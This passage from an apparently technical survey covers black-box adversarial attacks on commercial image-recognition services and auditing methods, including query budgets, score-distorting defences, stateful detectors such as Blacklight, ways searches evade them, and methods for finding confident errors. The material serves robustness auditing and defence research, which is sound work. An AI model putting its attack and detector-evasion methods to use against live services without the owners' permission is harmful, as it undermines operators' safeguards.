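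Resizing also affects the size of the search and how to interpret the norm. The photograph has 2.4 million colour values, while the model's input has 150,528. If the tester draws a pattern at the model's size and enlarges it to the photograph's size, its l-infinity norm stays the same but its l2 norm becomes four times as large. An l2 figure for a live service is therefore hard to interpret without the resolution at which the tester measured it.

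Some services may also crop the picture. A common preprocessing method for ImageNet networks shrinks it to 256 pixels square and keeps the central 224-pixel square, which discards about 23% of the area. Changes to the discarded border use up queries without affecting the scores. A tester can check for cropping by painting over the border and seeing whether any score changes. For their tests on Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, Brendel and colleagues first cropped each picture to a square and shrank it to 100 by 100 pixels, which left 30,000 values to search.

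Finally, the model scores the picture and the service returns only the highest-scoring labels. Once a label drops off that list, the tester knows only that its score is below the lowest one shown. If two small changes to the picture both leave the label off the list, the tester can't distinguish their effects on its score, so the gradient estimate is zero again. Recording the missing score as 0 would also exaggerate the effect of the search.

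### The same networks, locally and through DeepAPI

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, measured what these steps do to published attacks. They argue that many papers overestimate success on cloud services because the attacks rely on access that a real tester wouldn't have. They describe three common mistakes:

- Researchers alter the picture after resizing it. This assumes that the tester knows the model's input size, and it leaves far fewer values to search.
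- Researchers send invalid pixels. Bandits does not clip its values while estimating gradients, so some queries contain values below 0 or above 255, which a cloud service would reject.
- Researchers add changes to the raw numbers and skip the encoding that a picture goes through on its way to a service.

Wu and colleagues then ran SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. They ran each attack on local models and again through DeepAPI, a cloud service they built for the purpose and hosted on Microsoft's Azure platform. DeepAPI offers three standard networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3) and can return the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 scores, or labels alone.

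Square Attack and Bandits both succeeded less often through DeepAPI, though Wu and colleagues show the size of the drops only in charts. SimBA rarely succeeded in either setting, so its results were about the same in both. Its success rate was about 5%, and most searches used all 1,000 queries. SimBA did far better in its own paper's tests, which allowed more steps and set no cap on the size of the change. The l-infinity budget was probably the main reason for the gap, since it limits the change to any one value to a quarter of SimBA's usual step.

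Wu and colleagues ran the attacks on networks they knew, so they could attribute the drop to the handling of the picture rather than to a more robust model. A commercial service might also have a more robust model, so the results don't show how Google's or Clarifai's services would have fared. The title of their 2025 workshop version, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, is sound advice about applying local success rates to live services, but those services aren't necessarily safe. DPAttack fooled four commercial services on most pictures.

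### Demonstrations on commercial services

In the earliest of these demonstrations, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), the researchers altered pictures using their own networks and sent them to Clarifai, without running a search on the service. Clarifai's labels differed from those of their networks, so the researchers decided for themselves whether each answer was right. By their judgment, Clarifai labelled all 100 original pictures correctly. According to Ilyas and colleagues, 18% of the pictures built to produce a particular wrong label transferred to Clarifai.

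In 2017, Brendel and colleagues ran their search against two live Clarifai models, one that recognised over 500 brands and one that recognised over 10,000 celebrities. They showed five altered pictures for each model but did not report a success rate or the number of queries.

Ilyas and colleagues' search on Google Cloud Vision, which got a picture of skiers labelled "dog", dates from the same month. The service returned at most ten labels, a number that varied by picture. Its scores did not add up to 1, and Google published no full list of labels. The search therefore used the blending method for short score lists, starting from a photograph of a dog. For the final picture, the service ranked "dog" first and no longer returned any labels for skiing, but it also returned "snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%), which were both correct. The paper gives no query count for this search, which covered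 a single picture. The announcement, labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), offered both pictures for download, so readers could at least repeat the last query in Google's online demo.

In *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2018) reported defeating two live services, Clarifai's food detection and Baidu's animal identification. They aimed to reduce the number of queries, because most earlier attacks needed too many to be practical.

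In a 2019 paper, Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on Google Cloud Vision with 50 pictures, counting a success when all of the original top three labels disappeared from the answer. SimBA succeeded on 70% of the pictures within 5,000 queries. A label-only attack succeeded on 25%, though its changes also had to be no larger than SimBA's largest. With only 50 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around 70% runs from about 56% to 81%.

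Whether the search succeeded in one of their examples depends on how success is defined. The original picture showed camera equipment, and its top labels included "camera accessory" at 87% and "product" at 82%. After the search, the top labels were "weapon" and "gun", both at 94%. But the service had already given the original picture the labels "gun" at 61% and "weapon" at 53%, so the search greatly increased its confidence in an existing error. An auditor would have found that error with one query by reading the full list of labels for the original picture.

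Tests since then have used several other definitions:

- *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) describes targeted searches on Clarifai's celebrity model that took about 20,000 queries. The researchers tried five random pairs of celebrities and found the service harder to fool than the face-recognition model they had trained themselves.
- In *DP-TRAE* (2025), a success meant misleading Baidu's top three categories, which happened for 92% of 50 pictures. The search started from a change built on a local model, and many pictures fooled Baidu before the search had used up its queries.
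- *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports a transfer attack on Baidu with 60 pictures and two measures of success. The looser one requires a wrong top label, and the stricter one requires that the right label be missing from the top five.
- Wang and colleagues ran GreedyPixel on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition with at most 400 queries, enough to change up to 50 pixels by any amount. In the examples they show, the right label's score fell, sometimes to zero, but they give no success rate. A zero here could also mean that the label had dropped off the list.

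These results can't be ranked against each other because they rely on different definitions of success. The loosest requires only that a wrong label rank first, so a picture can pass even if the right label is second with nearly the same score. None of the definitions sets a confidence threshold, so none of the success rates measures how often the search finds confident errors.

### Money and time

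An audit of 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each takes up to a million queries. That would cost about $1,000 at the price Wu and colleagues cite ($1 per 1,000 queries), $1,500 at the Google price Guo and colleagues gave in 2019, and about $2,400 at the Clarifai price Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2018. The bill is lower if searches stop as soon as they succeed.

The cost of a search depends far more on the method than on the price per query. Ilyas and colleagues' label-only search takes a median of 2.7 million queries, which would cost about $6,500 for a typical image at the Clarifai price. Twenty queries to Google would cost 3 cents. High costs also limit the published evidence. Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with only one other attack on Google because some of the others might have cost up to $150 per image, and Liu and colleagues tested only one competitor for the same reason. Where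 a service penalises flagged queries, the weighted cost that Debenedetti and colleagues propose gives a better estimate than the bill.

Time can be the tighter limit. A local model on a graphics processor answers over 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes 0.5 to 2 seconds to answer one. At that speed, 1,000 queries for one image take 8 to 33 minutes, and a million queries sent one after another take 6 to 23 days.

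Sending queries in parallel saves time on some services. Wu and colleagues timed single queries and batches of 20. The last two columns show how long a million queries would take based on their timings.

| Service | One query | Average in a batch of 20 | A million, one at a time | A million, 20 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 0.45 s | 0.06 s | 5.2 days | 16 hours |
| DeepAPI | 0.54 s | 0.08 s | 6.2 days | 23 hours |
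| Imagga | 1.69 s | 1.10 s | 19.5 days | 12.7 days |

Wu and colleagues attribute the speed-up to load balancing, which spreads requests over several machines. Requests to Imagga sped up only a little, so a tester should time a small batch before planning an audit.

The simplest way to use parallel queries is to search on many images at once, which needs no change to the method. Speeding up the search on a single image is harder, because each query usually depends on the previous answer. Wu and colleagues' parallel version of SimBA tests a batch of directions from the same starting image and then applies all the helpful changes together. Changes that help individually can work against each other, so the tester should also query the combined image. Across the methods Wu and colleagues tested, parallel queries cut the attack time by a factor of about five.

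Thousands of nearly identical pictures arriving in parallel may look like an attack to the service's owner. An auditor should get the owner's permission and agree on a budget before starting, as the researchers did with Clarifai before the 2022 test.

### What an audit should report

The survey by Suya and colleagues is mainly about comparing attacks, but most of its advice applies to audits. Together with the problems specific to live services, it suggests reporting the following:

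- **Access.** The report should state how many queries the tester could send, and whether the tester had data or models similar to the service's. Suya and colleagues first tried pictures built on four surrogate models, then used Square Attack only on the pictures that failed to carry over. This cut the average from 2,317 queries to 117, so a query count means little if the reader doesn't know about the surrogates.
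- **Output.** Readers need to know whether the tester saw all scores, the top few or only a label, and how the tester treated labels that dropped off the list.
- **The file.** This covers the format, the resolution and any compression. The tester should save each altered picture, send the saved file once more, and count the error only if it appears again.
- **Total and median queries.** The total determines the bill, and the median describes a typical image. The average can be far from both. SimBA with DCT waves averaged 1,283 queries on ResNet-50, but its median was 582, because a few hard images pulled the average up.
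- **Errors found by the first query.** In Suya and colleagues' tests on Inception-v3, about 35% of images fell to Square Attack's first query, before the attack had received any feedback. Those errors reflect sensitivity to noise.
- **Failures.** Suppose 600 of 1,000 searches succeed after an average of 200 queries, and 400 stop at a limit of 1,000. The audit has used 520,000 queries, or 867 for each error found. Reporting only the 200 would make errors look four times as cheap as they were.
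- **Running time.** Some methods save queries by doing more computation between them. In one of Suya and colleagues' comparisons, a method based on Bayesian optimisation beat RayS when queries were scarce, but RayS found far more errors in the same amount of computing time.
- **Starting accuracy.** If a service mislabels 20% of the original pictures, a careless count starts with a 20% success rate. Suya and colleagues avoided this by choosing 100 images that all their target models classified correctly. An auditor looking for confident errors should keep the pictures that the service gets wrong at the start and list them separately, because those are natural errors. The originals should go through the same encoding as the altered pictures, since compression alone can flip a label near the decision boundary.

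## What a failed search shows

Suppose an audit searches 1,000 pictures within an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and finds an error for only 50 of them. The classifier may be robust within that budget. The search may have been too weak or too short, or file encoding and resizing may have erased its changes to the pictures. Or the service may hide errors without removing them, by altering the scores it returns or cutting off the search. The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and more than one may apply.

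### Searches that are too weak

A small change to a search can make a fragile classifier look robust. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) ran several versions of Square Attack on an undefended WideResNet-50, with 2,500 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the network initially classified correctly. The network still classified 1.6% of the pictures correctly after the standard version, but 58.1% after a version based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a change that makes the margin worse. An auditor who had run only the annealing version might have concluded that the network was fairly robust.

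The simplest safeguard is to run the same tool, with the same settings, on a public network known to be easy to fool. If the search fails there too, its failure on the service means very little. A search can also fail because it makes too few queries. GreedyPixel's success rate on large ImageNet pictures rose sharply when it was allowed five times as many.

### Random Logit Scaling

Some services may return scores designed to mislead a search. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply all the logits by a random number *m* before softmax, and draw a new *m* for every query. This amounts to a random temperature of 1/*m*. The ratio between any two class probabilities becomes

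$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

As with any change of temperature, the confidence changes but the label, accuracy and decision boundary stay the same. With *m* between 0.5 and 10, a true confidence of 0.94 could come back as anything from about 0.74 to practically 1. During a search, a lower margin could therefore mean that a change helped or only that *m* happened to be small. One small *m* can also leave a random search with a low margin that no later change seems to beat.

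Dashtbani and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates.

| Search | No defence | *m* from 0.5 to 10 | *m* from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
| Bandits | 100% | 25.7% | 1.6% |

The network had the same errors for all nine figures. With the wider range of *m*, an auditor who relied on Bandits would have found almost none of those errors.

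The defence raises the expected calibration error from 0.027 to about 0.040 with the narrow range and 0.045 with the wide one. The wide-range figure almost equals the network's error rate of 4.47%, which is what the calibration error would be if every prediction had a confidence of 1. The defence therefore turns nearly all of the network's natural errors into confident ones, so an auditor who counts errors with confidence above 0.9 would be counting an effect of the defence.

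Dashtbani and colleagues also tested a search that accounts for the randomness by averaging repeated queries. With 100 repeats per step, Square Attack succeeded on 72% to 74% of pictures, and its successes took about 2,100 queries on average, compared with 115 on the undefended network. Without averaging, extra queries barely helped. With the wide range, success rose only from 44.5% at 1,000 queries to 46.2% at 10,000. The paper takes this as a sign of "genuine robustness". That seems wrong, because the defence can't remove an error without changing a label. The plateau does show that extra queries alone won't get an ordinary score-based search past the defence.

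Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does little against label-only searches. Their argument that such searches need thousands of queries rather than dozens is out of date for untargeted searches. Liu and colleagues' successful searches averaged 180 queries on an undefended ResNet-50.

### Dashed Line Defense

Random answers are easy to notice, and averaging weakens their effect. The defence of Fu and colleagues gives the same answer every time. It takes the true margin between the top two classes, measured in logits, and replaces it with a false one. The margins are divided into intervals of length τ. If *b* is the start of an interval and *r* is how far the true margin lies above it, the reported margin is one of

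$$\text{upper: } b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r \qquad\qquad \text{lower: } b + h\tau - h\,r$$

Narrow stripes within each interval decide which formula applies. On the upper branch, a better picture gets a lower reported margin, as it should. On the lower branch it gets a higher one. With the paper's settings (τ = 6, *h* = 0.3, and stripes 0.12 wide), a random search could go like this:

| True margin | Branch | Reported margin | Decision |
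|---|---|---|---|
| 4.90 | Upper | 5.23 | Starting point |
| 4.75 | Lower | 0.38 | Keep |
| 3.50 | Lower | 0.75 | Undo |
| 0.50 | Upper | 2.15 | Undo |

The search is now stuck at 4.75. It has rejected a picture that was almost at the decision boundary, and every other picture in the interval with a smaller true margin will look worse too. The search can escape only by making a single change large enough to flip the label.

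The label and the boundary again stay the same, so accuracy does too. Reported confidence can change a lot in either direction. With two classes, the service would report a true confidence of 0.99 (a true margin of 4.75) as 0.59, and a true confidence of 0.62 (a true margin of 0.50) as 0.90. A threshold of 0.9 would then miss real confident errors and pick up some errors that are close to ties.

Fu and colleagues prove that a search taking small steps is very unlikely to get through a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. With the settings above, its chance of success is at most 1 in 2,048 if it starts from a margin of at least 6 (a two-class confidence above 0.997) and each step moves the margin by less than 0.5. Real searches don't always meet these conditions, and standard Square Attack still fooled the defended WideResNet-50 on 27.7% of pictures.

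They also tested searches adapted to defences of this kind. The table shows WideResNet-50's remaining accuracy after these searches. AAA is the older score-adjusting defence, tested here in the version that bends the margin into a wave.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Accepts some worse changes at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
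| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Reversing the search direction hurt AAA badly and Dashed Line Defense hardly at all. Dashtbani and colleagues independently found the same weakness in AAA when a reversing search raised Square Attack's success against it from 45.8% to 81.4%. Annealing is a weak test of any defence, since it left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. Fu and colleagues nonetheless present the 60.9% accuracy their defence kept under annealing as its worst case. It is still unknown how far accuracy would fall under a strong search designed for this defence.

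### Gradient confusion

The gradient confusion defence of Javeri and colleagues is also deterministic, but it works out a separate distortion for each picture. The operator has the model and can compute the true gradient of the margin *L*. The defence then looks for false probabilities whose margin *L̃* would lead a search in a different direction:

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \langle \nabla_x L,\ \nabla_x \tilde L \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le \xi$$

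Here *p* contains the true probabilities, *p̃* contains the reported ones, and ξ is the limit on the total change, which the paper sets at 0.5. The inner product is smallest when the two gradients point in opposite directions. An exact solution is impractical, so the defence uses an approximation, which adds about 15% to the time per prediction.

In practice, over searches on ten ImageNet pictures, the average angle between the two gradients ranged from about 24° to 84°, often near 50°, so they didn't end up opposed. For very small random steps, the chance that the true and reported margins move in opposite directions is the angle divided by 180°, so at 50° a random search would get about 28% of its decisions wrong. Square Attack takes much larger steps, so this is only a rough guide.

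The defence still cut Square Attack's l-infinity success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer. On the ResNet-18, successful searches averaged 11 queries, down from 112 without the defence, so most of the errors found must have come from the first few changes, before feedback could matter much. Random Logit Scaling produced a similar pattern on an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the average fell from 74 queries to 14. An auditor who sees many early successes followed by almost none should suspect that the scores are misleading.

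The defence doesn't change the top label, so the accuracy and decision boundary stay the same, but it distorts the probabilities more than competing defences do. The absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. Because probabilities must still sum to 1, a total change of 0.58 moves about 0.29 from some classes to others, so the defence could return an original probability of 0.95 as 0.66.

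Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive searches on the vision transformer. Averaging repeated queries succeeded on 24.0% of pictures and reversing direction on 30.1%, so neither beat the plain search. This is weak evidence because averaging was designed for random defences and can't help when repeating a query always returns the same answer, while reversal was designed for AAA. A search built for gradient confusion might do better.

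| | Random Logit Scaling | Dashed Line Defense | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary and accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Reported confidence | Random, usually too high | Too high or too low | Shifted by a different amount for each picture |
| Same picture sent twice | Scores differ | Same scores | Same scores |
| Test by a search that knew of it | Yes; averaging recovered much of the loss | Yes, but the most damaging search was weak | Only by searches built for other defences |

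### Detectors that remember queries

A service can also return its scores unchanged and monitor queries for signs of a search. Searches use many nearly identical inputs, so a *stateful detector* stores recent queries and flags new ones that closely resemble them. Blacklight, a widely studied example, rounds the pixel values, cuts each picture into short windows and stores a fingerprint of each. It flags a picture when enough of its fingerprints match those of an earlier picture. The operator can then block the account or investigate.

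Similarity alone catches innocent users as well. Stills from a security camera all share a background, for example. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, add a second stage that looks at how scores change over time. The first stage groups similar pictures, using some secret randomness in the rounding. Once a group has 15 queries, the second stage follows the score of the class predicted for the first picture. In a search, each query builds on earlier answers, so this score tends to drift. In a set of camera stills, Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a pattern. They measure the difference with the Ljung–Box test:

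$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here *n* is the number of queries in the group, ρ̂<sub>*k*</sub> is the correlation between scores *k* queries apart, and *h* is the largest gap considered. The detector raises an alarm when *Q* is large enough that its p-value is below 0.025. The operator always has the scores, so the detector also works when the searcher sees only labels.

Lee and colleagues tested sequences of 50 queries on ImageNet. Five kinds of search produced 100 of the sequences. The other 300 were not searches and consisted of unrelated pictures, noisy copies of one picture, and camera stills.

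| Detector | Searches flagged | Innocent sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 100% | 63% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41% | 0% |
| Two-stage detector | 100% | 0% |

In a harder test they hid the first 50 queries of each search among thousands of other pictures. On ImageNet, the two-stage detector caught nearly all of the search queries, and on average 6% of the queries it flagged were innocent. Blacklight's default settings caught 91%, and 42% of what it flagged was innocent. (The paper calls these last percentages false positive rates, a term that usually means the share of innocent queries flagged.)

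The detector raised no false alarms in 300 sequences, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is a lot for a busy service. Scores from a slowly changing video might also drift, though none of the 100 camera sequences set off the alarm. The detector needed about 45 queries on average to identify a search on ImageNet, and some recent searches would already have succeeded by then.

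Lee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both report searches that evaded the detector Blacklight, so a lack of alarms does not prove that nobody has been searching.

For an auditor, the more common problem is that the operator detects the search. If the service stops answering after 45 queries, the auditor has run a 45-query search, whatever limit the audit plan gives. The operator may also respond in a way that is less obvious than a block. The auditor should arrange an exemption beforehand, or at least ask for a log of the queries that the detector flagged.

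### Obfuscated gradients

Research on white-box attacks has shown how misleading a failed search can be. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them appeared robust because their gradients were broken, random or numerically unusable. The paper's attacks overcame six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's own paper had set for attackers.

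One of the seven randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought it computationally impossible to account for all the random choices. An attack that averaged over a sample of those choices brought accuracy to zero. Another defense, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no answers (is it above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on), which have no useful slope. Its reported accuracy, when combined with adversarial training, was 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% by using a smooth stand-in for the yes-or-no steps.

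A sign of the problem had appeared earlier, when images built to fool a different model reduced the thermometer network's accuracy to 67%. Attacks that use the network's own gradients should do at least as well. When a method with less information finds more errors, the other method's extra information is probably misleading.

A failed search can reflect real robustness, but that is believable only after several different attempts have failed. For example, a classifier defended only by adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 within a perturbation budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not show that it was less robust than claimed.

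### Checks on a null result

The first check is to increase the perturbation budget. At an l-infinity budget of 1, a search can turn any picture into any other, so a working untargeted search has to succeed every time. The altered pictures no longer count as errors at that size, because the true label may have changed, but a search that still fails is not working on this service. Smaller increases are useful too. Doubling the budget to 0.1 raised Square Attack's success rate against Random Logit Scaling on ResNet-18 to between 85% and 94%. With the wider range of *m*, Bandits succeeded on only 0.5% of pictures at the doubled budget, compared with 1.6% at the smaller one. A rising success rate shows that the search is not completely broken, but it doesn't rule out a defence, since Square Attack's success rate rose even though the scores were false.

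Next, the auditor should send the same file repeatedly. If the scores change, something in the service is random. This test needs pictures whose top two classes are nearly tied. With *m* between 0.5 and 1,000 and scores rounded to four decimals, a two-class picture with a logit gap of 3 would come back as 1.0000 almost every time, and 20 repeats would reveal the randomness only about 5% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, the chance is about 87%. Steady scores do not rule out Dashed Line Defense or gradient confusion. A slow blend between two pictures might expose Dashed Line Defense, because its reported margin jumps up and down, while an ordinary network's would change fairly smoothly.

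The third check compares four kinds of search on the same pictures: one estimates gradients, one searches at random, one uses only labels, and one tries altered pictures built to fool another model. The last two ignore the scores, so false scores can't mislead them. If they find errors that the score-based searches missed, the scores are probably misleading those searches. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the best attack for each picture instead of the best attack overall. Two searches that each find errors on 40 of 100 pictures may together find errors on anywhere from 40 to 80.

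Finally, the auditor should ask the operator for an undefended copy. All three score-disturbing defences are wrappers around an unchanged model, so the operator can switch them off without retraining. The copy and the live service should give the same label on every ordinary picture. If they don't, the copy is a different model or the defence does more than adjust scores. If they do, an error found on the copy is also an error on the live service, and the auditor can confirm it with one query. The report should then give both the true confidence from the copy and the confidence that users see.

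| Outcome | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The search also fails on a network that is easy to fool | The search is too weak, and the result reveals nothing about the service |
| The search fails even with an unlimited budget | The search is not working on this service |
| Scores vary when the same file is sent again | Score-based results are unreliable until repeated with averaging or on an undefended copy |
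| Label-only or transferred pictures reveal errors that score-based searches missed | The errors exist, and the scores may be hiding them |
| The service flags or blocks the search | The detector works against this search; the classifier remains untested beyond that point |
| The undefended copy has errors that searches on the live service miss | The defence makes errors harder to find but does not remove them |
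| Several strong searches fail on the undefended copy, and succeed at larger budgets | The classifier is probably robust for pictures like these, within this budget and norm |

Only the last outcome supports a claim of robustness, and only a limited one. If the searches fail on all of 300 randomly chosen pictures, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would succeed on fewer than about 1% of similar pictures. The 1% figure applies only to those searches with that number of queries. A better search could still find errors in the same 300 pictures. Ruling out errors would take a mathematical proof about the model, which requires more than query access.

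## Using perturbation distance to find confident errors in unaltered data

A search that alters an input until its label flips also measures how large a change the input needed. The size of that change may help an auditor find confident errors in unaltered data.

The auditor has a classifier behind an interface, a large set of unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting, and an oracle who can label a few dozen of them. The auditor can easily send every input once to get its predicted label and confidence. The hard part is choosing which inputs to show the oracle. If 2,000 predictions include 40 confident errors, labelling 50 at random would find one of them on average. Labelling the 50 least confident predictions would find more errors, but mostly ones the auditor could already suspect from their low confidence.

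Most papers narrow the task to a *critical class*, a label that has serious consequences when assigned wrongly, such as "healthy" for a scan that shows disease. The search then covers only inputs that the classifier gave this label with confidence above a threshold, usually 0.65 when there are two classes. Many errors that count as confident in these papers would not pass a threshold of 0.9.

### Paying people to beat the classifier

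The earliest approach relied on people to find the errors. *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 workshop paper by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, concerns a system that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. The paper gives an example of why random checks fail. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right on 95% of pages of each kind, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier passed as harmless. Those pages also include about 1,000 harmless ones that the classifier marked as hateful.

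Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to submit URLs of pages that the classifier would misclassify. At first every error earned the same bonus, and workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier marked as hateful, because those were easier to find. The final design split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and scaled the bonus, up to 50 cents, with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

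For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% of a sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had called the page harmless with 100% confidence. The errors that workers found also had patterns in common. A model trained on some of them classified the rest fairly well but did poorly on the errors from the even sample.

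Workers could choose from the whole web, so the 27% does not indicate how often the classifier fails on the pages it normally receives, but it does show that people with a reason to look could easily find confident errors. Later projects varied the idea. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 public challenge to find misclassified photographs in Open Images, a large public collection. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, workers see a readable rule that approximates how the model makes its confident predictions and try to find a case that contradicts the rule.

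### Letting an algorithm choose what to label

People can't search the web for errors when they need to know how a classifier handles one hospital's scans. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) proposed an algorithm that picks inputs from a fixed set and learns from the oracle's answers. They assume that errors caused by biased training data cluster together. For example, a classifier trained on dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats would probably label many light-furred dogs "cat".

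The method first sorts the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats each group as a slot machine with an unknown payout, a set-up called a *multi-armed bandit*. The oracle labels one input from each group, and after that the next label goes to the group with the highest index:

$$\text{index}_i = \bar u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_i}}$$

Here *ū<sub>i</sub>* is the average reward from group *i* so far, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the number of its members the auditor has labelled, and *N* is the number labelled across all groups. Suppose the auditor has labelled 50 items, including ten from one group, which contained four errors, and two from another, which contained none. If each error counts as a reward of 1, the indexes are 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 and 0 + 1.98 = 1.98, so the auditor next labels an item from the second, barely explored group. The full method also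 subtracts a labelling cost from the reward and gives old results less weight as a group runs out of unlabelled members.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this on film reviews, film sentences, product reviews and pictures of cats and dogs, and found that errors clustered. The entropy of the errors' distribution over the groups is lower when a few groups hold most of the errors. It was 32% to 37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes. On the cat and dog pictures, the method came closer to a perfect chooser than random sampling or labelling the least confident predictions first did.

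A bandit that has found a rich group keeps returning to it. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, show the first five errors that an ideal version of the bandit found among the cat and dog pictures, and most are striped cats near a cage. A sixth would tell the auditor almost nothing. They therefore score a whole set of discovered errors *S* by how well it covers the data:

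$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{q \in S}\, \text{sim}(x, q)$$

The sum runs over all the inputs under test, *c<sub>x</sub>* is the confidence of the prediction on *x*, and sim is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs get further apart. An error in an unexplored region adds much more to *U* than one next to an error already found. Their search picks the input with the highest expected gain. On this measure, it scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit and reached, on average, 61% of the score of a greedy search that was given the locations of all the errors.

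Bansal and Weld reported that it also beat the simple rule of labelling the least confident predictions first. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, repeated the comparison on 1,000 random samples from each of the same four data sets, and the simple rule scored higher on all four. They argue that *U* rewards errors that lie near confident predictions, even if the errors themselves are not confident. A search can therefore score well by collecting many easy, low-confidence errors.

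### Counting errors against expectation

Maurer and Bennette had a more basic objection, which applies to the bandit and the coverage search alike. Some errors are expected at any confidence below 100%, so finding them at the expected rate reveals nothing that the scores had not disclosed. They proposed to judge a search by the standardized discovery ratio (SDR), which they adapted from a statistic that compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected from its patients' initial risk:

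$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - \hat p_q)}$$

Here *Q* is the set of inputs the oracle labelled, and *p̂<sub>q</sub>* is the classifier's confidence in its prediction on input *q*. Twenty predictions at 95% confidence should contain 20 × 0.05 = 1 error. If the oracle finds four errors, the SDR is 4.

With so few labels, the ratio is noisy. If each of the 20 predictions had a 5% chance of being wrong, four or more errors would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time, so an SDR of 4 is fairly good evidence that the true error rate is higher. Two or more errors would occur 26% of the time, so an SDR of 2 is very weak evidence. At higher confidence, a single error can produce a very large ratio. Twenty predictions at 99.9% confidence should contain 0.02 errors on average, so one error gives an SDR of 50. An auditor should report the observed and expected error counts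 along with the ratio.

The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores. For example, if 20 two-class predictions each have a logit gap of 3 and four of them are wrong, their confidence at a temperature of 1 is 0.953 and the SDR is 4.2. At a temperature of 2, the confidence falls to 0.818 and the SDR to 1.1. The classifier makes the same mistakes in both cases, so the ratio is hard to interpret until the scores are calibrated.

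A high SDR in a chosen sample does not imply that the classifier is miscalibrated overall. Suppose 100 predictions made with 95% confidence include five errors, the expected number. If a search selects 20 of these predictions, including four of the errors, the SDR is 4 for those 20 and 0.25 for the remaining 80. The search has found a kind of input on which the classifier's confidence is too high, but its confidence is too low on the other inputs, so the average is correct.

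Maurer and Bennette built a search for this purpose. It fits a logistic regression to the oracle's answers to predict which inputs are wrong, and gives each error a reward of ln(1/(1 − *p̂*)), where *p̂* is the classifier's confidence. The reward is 4.6 for an error at 0.99 confidence and about 1 for one at 0.65. A penalty for leaving regions uncovered keeps the search spread out. On the cat and dog pictures, its median SDR was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit. On film reviews and film sentences, where the overconfidence lay just above the threshold, all the methods did about equally well. The regression can't start until the oracle has found at least one error, which can take many labels when errors are rare.

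### Adversarial Distance

Bennette and colleagues looked for a clue that is available before the oracle has labelled anything. Their method, *Adversarial Distance*, compares how much change a prediction needs before it flips with how much change other predictions at the same confidence need:

$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \text{MAE}\bigl(x, A(x)\bigr) - F(\hat p_x)$$

*A(x)* is an altered version of *x* with a different predicted label. MAE is the mean absolute error, here the average change per pixel. *F* is the change expected at the classifier's confidence in *x*. The search goes as follows:

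1. Send every image to the classifier and keep those that receive the critical label with confidence above 0.65.
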